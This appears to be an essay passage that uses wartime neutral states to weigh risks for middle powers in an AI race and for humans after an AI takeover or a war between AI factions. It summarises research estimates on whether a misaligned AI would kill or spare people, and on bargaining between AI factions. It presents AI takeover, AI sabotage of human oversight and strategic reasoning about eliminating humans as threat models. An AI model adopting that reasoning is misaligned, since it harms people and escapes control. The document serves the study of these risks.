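Advanced chips are the closest modern equivalent to Swedish ore. Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. In a 2026 post, the research organisation Forethought proposes that countries like these use their position to secure access to leading AI systems. If the United States refused, these countries would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

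The wartime cases suggest a danger in this plan. Sweden's ore sales helped protect it from Germany but led the Allies to plan an occupation of the mines. American export controls already keep the best chips from China. China would therefore lose less than the United States if the factories stopped, and might gain from the damage to its rival. Selling to both sides would be safer, if both sides allowed it. (Taiwan is a poor test of any of this, since its dispute with China is much older than the chip industry.)

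Forethought also suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States cut off access. Sweden and Switzerland made comparable threats, but the mines and tunnels they threatened to destroy were their own. A switch on someone else's territory is more provocative, and the United States would have a strong motive to disable it once it no longer needed its allies. Forethought accepts that the allies' leverage shrinks with time and advises them to use it early.

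A country with no such leverage can ally itself with one power, a strategy that *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war. Even then, the ally would have no way to stop the patron from violating its sovereignty. The Baltic states were in that position after they let in Soviet garrisons.

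### Would AI make war between the powers more likely?

Rivals can count each other's aircraft and missiles, but the strength of an AI system is much harder to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. A government could also fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by learning to find and destroy nuclear submarines. Fearon, whose work on commitment problems informs the earlier cases, doubts that even a far more intelligent system could defeat every countermeasure. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

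Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres, and that this threat already works as a deterrent. But Amadori and colleagues expect deterrence to fail if the race becomes predictable or easy to observe, because a government that can see it is about to lose permanently will probably attack first.

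Third countries that host data centres or make chips would be early targets. Their safety would also depend on how likely each power thought the other was to move in first. A government that cannot tell how capable its rival's AI is would have even less evidence for that judgement than Hitler had in 1940.

### One AI in control of everything

Greenblatt and other writers on the second situation usually start with a takeover, in which AI systems acting badly against their developers' intentions, and under no human group's control, seize practically all power. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that if such an AI did not care about humans, it would kill them because it could use the materials and energy that keep them alive. Killing them also seems easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a competing AI.

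Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post in 2023 that the AI would gain almost nothing by killing humans. He guessed that its resources would increase by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing humans would mainly delay the AI, since developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Keeping the Earth livable might slow it down by more like a month than a year. Christiano thought that even a very weak preference for human survival would outweigh such a small loss. He still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent.

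Greenblatt (2025) examines the same question in more detail in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI might have to move people into shelters while it boiled the oceans. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that it would do so.

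He estimates that if AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die, and the chance of extinction would be 25 per cent. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. Most of the rest comes from deaths during the takeover and from AIs that want to kill or alter people. In a later, less optimistic comment, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at 35 per cent, and the chance of something close to extinction at 25 per cent.

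A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving up a little for it. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents will buy only peaches. An AI could likewise prefer that humans survive, but prefer one more galaxy to their survival. Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he means being willing to make small sacrifices in actual decisions, and that most people would not kill a planet of aliens for a little more space. This disagreement matters more than the exact amount an AI would have to give up to spare humans, because an AI with the preferences the reader described would not give up even one part in a trillion.

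Soares also told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but that it might then build a replica that suited its preferences better than the people who already existed. He gave Greenblatt much the same answer on Twitter, and was sceptical of Greenblatt's suggestion that aliens might one day pay the AI for having kept humans alive. He thought most versions of this scenario involved copying and storing people in a way that they would call death.

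### Two or more AIs at war

The arguments that an AI would give up little by letting humans survive depend on it having plenty of time. Christiano thought that war between powerful AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because a faction at war does not have that time. AI systems as a group gain very little from being a few days faster, but one of them can gain a much larger share at the expense of the others.

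Greenblatt also thinks a slight motive would not protect people if several AIs were in a huge industrial race that they could not coordinate to stop, and if sparing humans would take up a substantial part of any one AI's resources. This is one reason he gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would fail, but he does not give it a separate figure. His overall estimates therefore average over takeovers that lead to a race and takeovers that don't, and the danger to people caught in a race would presumably be higher.

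Suppose two factions start with equal industry, which doubles every month, and one stops expanding for a month to move people into shelters. It will end up with half as much industry as its rival. If industry doubles every week, a three-day pause leaves it with about a quarter less than its rival. A faction in that position might care about humans and still decide that it could not risk waiting.

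Christiano's figure of one part in a billion for sparing humans is also a share of everything that AI systems might eventually obtain in space. During a war, each side would care about its share of the land, power stations and factories already available, and humans use a great deal of those. Agriculture alone takes up about a third of the world's land. The winner could easily provide for humans after the war, but they might all be dead by then.

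Soares does not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He attributes his disagreement with Christiano to different views of how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI could win almost at once, there would be no second belligerent and no neutral position for humans, so the history of neutral states would have little relevance. Several companies in two countries are now building leading systems, which gives some support to Christiano's view but does not settle how quickly one system could pull ahead later.

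Christiano, Greenblatt and Soares do not base their arguments on the world wars. Applying the four factors to their scenarios extends the historical pattern, and that extension becomes less certain the more the AI systems differ from governments.

### What would count as a route or an airfield

Two AI factions would need electricity, chips, cooling water and the factories that make their machines. Humans live next to nearly all of these and depend on the same power lines and ports for their own supplies. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may lie inside cities, so attacks on them would kill many civilians. He is writing about a war between AI systems and humans, but an attack by one AI faction on another's data centres would cause the same casualties.

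In a war between AI-run factions over the world's power and computing, few populated regions would be out of the way, so much of the inhabited world would have high positional value. In the world wars, by contrast, Germany could reach France without crossing Switzerland. Remote communities might escape the fighting at first, but they would be safe only until one side's industry expanded far enough to need their land or change their climate.

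Humans could also have denial value, because a faction might worry that its rival would recruit them as workers or saboteurs, or that they would build another AI to compete with both. The Dutch stayed out of the First World War partly by persuading each side that they would resist the other. Humanity has no single government that could make such a promise. Different countries would probably back different factions, much as the king and prime minister of Greece favored different sides in 1915, which would give each faction a reason to move in before the other.

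### What humans could still supply

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would also doom itself, because humans run the power grid and make the spare parts. The most advanced processors last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary skill is unwritten, and engineers learn it from one another. An AI could not be confident of replacing them until it had tried, and humans would more easily notice an AI practising chip manufacture than one lying about its goals.

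AI systems' dependence on human workers is the nearest equivalent to Swedish ore or the Swiss tunnels, and for a while it could protect people well. But AI systems have strong reasons to end that dependence, and developers are trying to help them. AI Impacts accepts that robots as dexterous as human hands would greatly reduce the risk to the AI, although it would still have to learn each skill. A commenter on the post thought AI Impacts was still underestimating how many partial solutions a resourceful AI would find.

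Sweden became harder to invade as its ore became less important, because Germany was running out of troops. Humans, by contrast, would probably become easier to overpower as their work became less important, because the same progress that let an AI faction do without human workers would make it better at overcoming human resistance.

Some human services might stay useful for longer. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could want human allies during a transitional period, which would be a reason to avoid killing people. Rival factions might compete for the cooperation of governments that still controlled armies or mines. Those governments could then trade with both sides, as Sweden and Switzerland did. This arrangement would need to last until the war ended or humans had some other protection.

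### Would resistance help?

A neutral state's army made invasion harder, and sometimes that was enough to deter it. Against AI factions, the ability to resist could instead make an attack more likely. Christiano suggested that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially a weak AI that had good reason to fear humans. Greenblatt also expects more deaths during a takeover if the AIs are less powerful. Belgium's army reform of 1913 is a mild historical parallel.

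In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disputes Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would die. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He therefore expects few outcomes in which billions die and the rest survive. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent of humanity. But he also gives a 63 per cent chance that AI will kill less than 1 per cent of people, because in many futures humans detect and stop a hostile system, or never face one.

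Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Several readers replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI might not. That objection is strong if the AI has no use for humans, but weaker if it still needs workers or wants to avoid provoking a nuclear power while it builds up its strength.

If there were two AI-run factions, each would have to keep its best forces for fighting the other. Germany was in this position in 1918, when it had too few troops to threaten the whole of the Netherlands. Human resistance might therefore deter a faction if it tied down forces the faction could not spare. This would work only while human armies were strong enough to do so, which might not be long, because software can copy itself much faster than Germany could train a division.

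### Could AI factions keep their promises?

Greenblatt's exception depends on the AIs being unable to coordinate. If two factions could agree that each would spend a month moving people to safety, neither would fall behind, and even slight concern for humans might again be enough to protect them. This depends on whether AI systems could make the binding promises that Britain and Germany could not make about Norway.

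Goldstein analyses this with Fearon's bargaining model, in which two sides dispute some resources and a war would destroy part of them. Suppose one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total. The stronger side can then expect 72 per cent of the original total from fighting (0.9 × 0.8), and the weaker side 8 per cent. Any settlement that gives the weaker side between 8 and 28 per cent is better for both than war.

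A settlement fails if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose a faction has an even chance of winning a war today, and so can expect 40 per cent from fighting, but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. By then its rival will concede at most 28 per cent, whatever the rival promises now. If only the final division matters, the weakening faction does better by attacking immediately. Goldstein expects such shifts to be unusually large and sudden with AI, because capabilities can jump and AI systems can help to improve themselves. He is writing about conflict between AI and humans, but two AI factions growing at different speeds would have the same problem.

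AI might also help to solve this problem. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could monitor arms agreements and might let countries bind themselves to a promise. Forethought describes one such promise to countries without leading AI, in which the United States could build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) that refused to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, however much richer America became.

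Making the refusal permanent would be difficult. America would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb the data centres that run it, which would mean giving up military and political power to an AI. Other countries would also have trouble checking that the refusal was permanent, because inspecting how the system was trained would not be enough. Forethought compares this check to predicting who would win a civil war. Two AI factions would have the same difficulty with each other, unless they could inspect each other's workings far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect an AI system today.

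Another obstacle, according to Goldstein, is the lack of familiar limits. Human armies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a river because both sides recognised the limit and had something similar to lose. Humans and AIs may have nothing equivalent to exchange, since an AI faction may have no civilians or farms to protect. Two AI factions would be more alike and might find it easier to agree on limits, such as sparing each other's power stations, but their similarity would not lead them to spare human cities as well.

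Even a perfectly enforceable treaty between AI factions could harm bystanders. The Baltic states lost their independence as a result of the German-Soviet pact of August 1939. If AI factions learned to trust each other, they might divide the territory humans live on instead of protecting it. Binding promises would help humans only if at least one faction wanted humans to survive, or if humans had something to offer while the factions were still negotiating the terms.

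### What protected occupied peoples

Neutral states that failed to stay out of the war were usually occupied, and most of their people survived, as the great majority of Belgians, Dutch and Norwegians did under the Germans. One reason was that occupiers wanted crops, coal and factory work, and needed people to produce them. This did not save the millions of people whom the Nazi regime murdered. An AI faction that could run farms and factories with machines, or had no use for farms, would lack even this reason for restraint.

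The belligerents also needed the same air, water and temperatures as the people they conquered. A German general had no interest in making Belgium uninhabitable, because his own soldiers had to live there. Machines can work in conditions that would kill humans, so an AI faction could destroy the human environment as a side effect of building things, without invading anyone or considering them enemies.

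The gap in power between AI factions and humans could also be much wider than the gap between Germany and its small neighbours. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power. He compares a war against much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing. If the AI side in the bargaining example had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only a thousandth of the resources, humans could bargain for at most 0.2 per cent of them. That might be enough to live on if the resources included other planets, but not if they included only the Earth.

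Countries between the United States and China are closer to the historical cases on all three points, as long as humans remain in charge. Their people would still be useful as workers and customers, and both powers would need a habitable planet. Some have nuclear weapons or powerful allies. If one power's AI gave it an overwhelming lead, these countries would lose much of their bargaining power, but the people governing that power would still have some reasons to keep other people alive.

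Sweden and Switzerland were safe once Germany had lost, because the victors did not want to conquer them. In a war between AI factions, whichever side won would be an AI faction. Humans would be safer after its victory only if it was already willing to leave them enough to live on.
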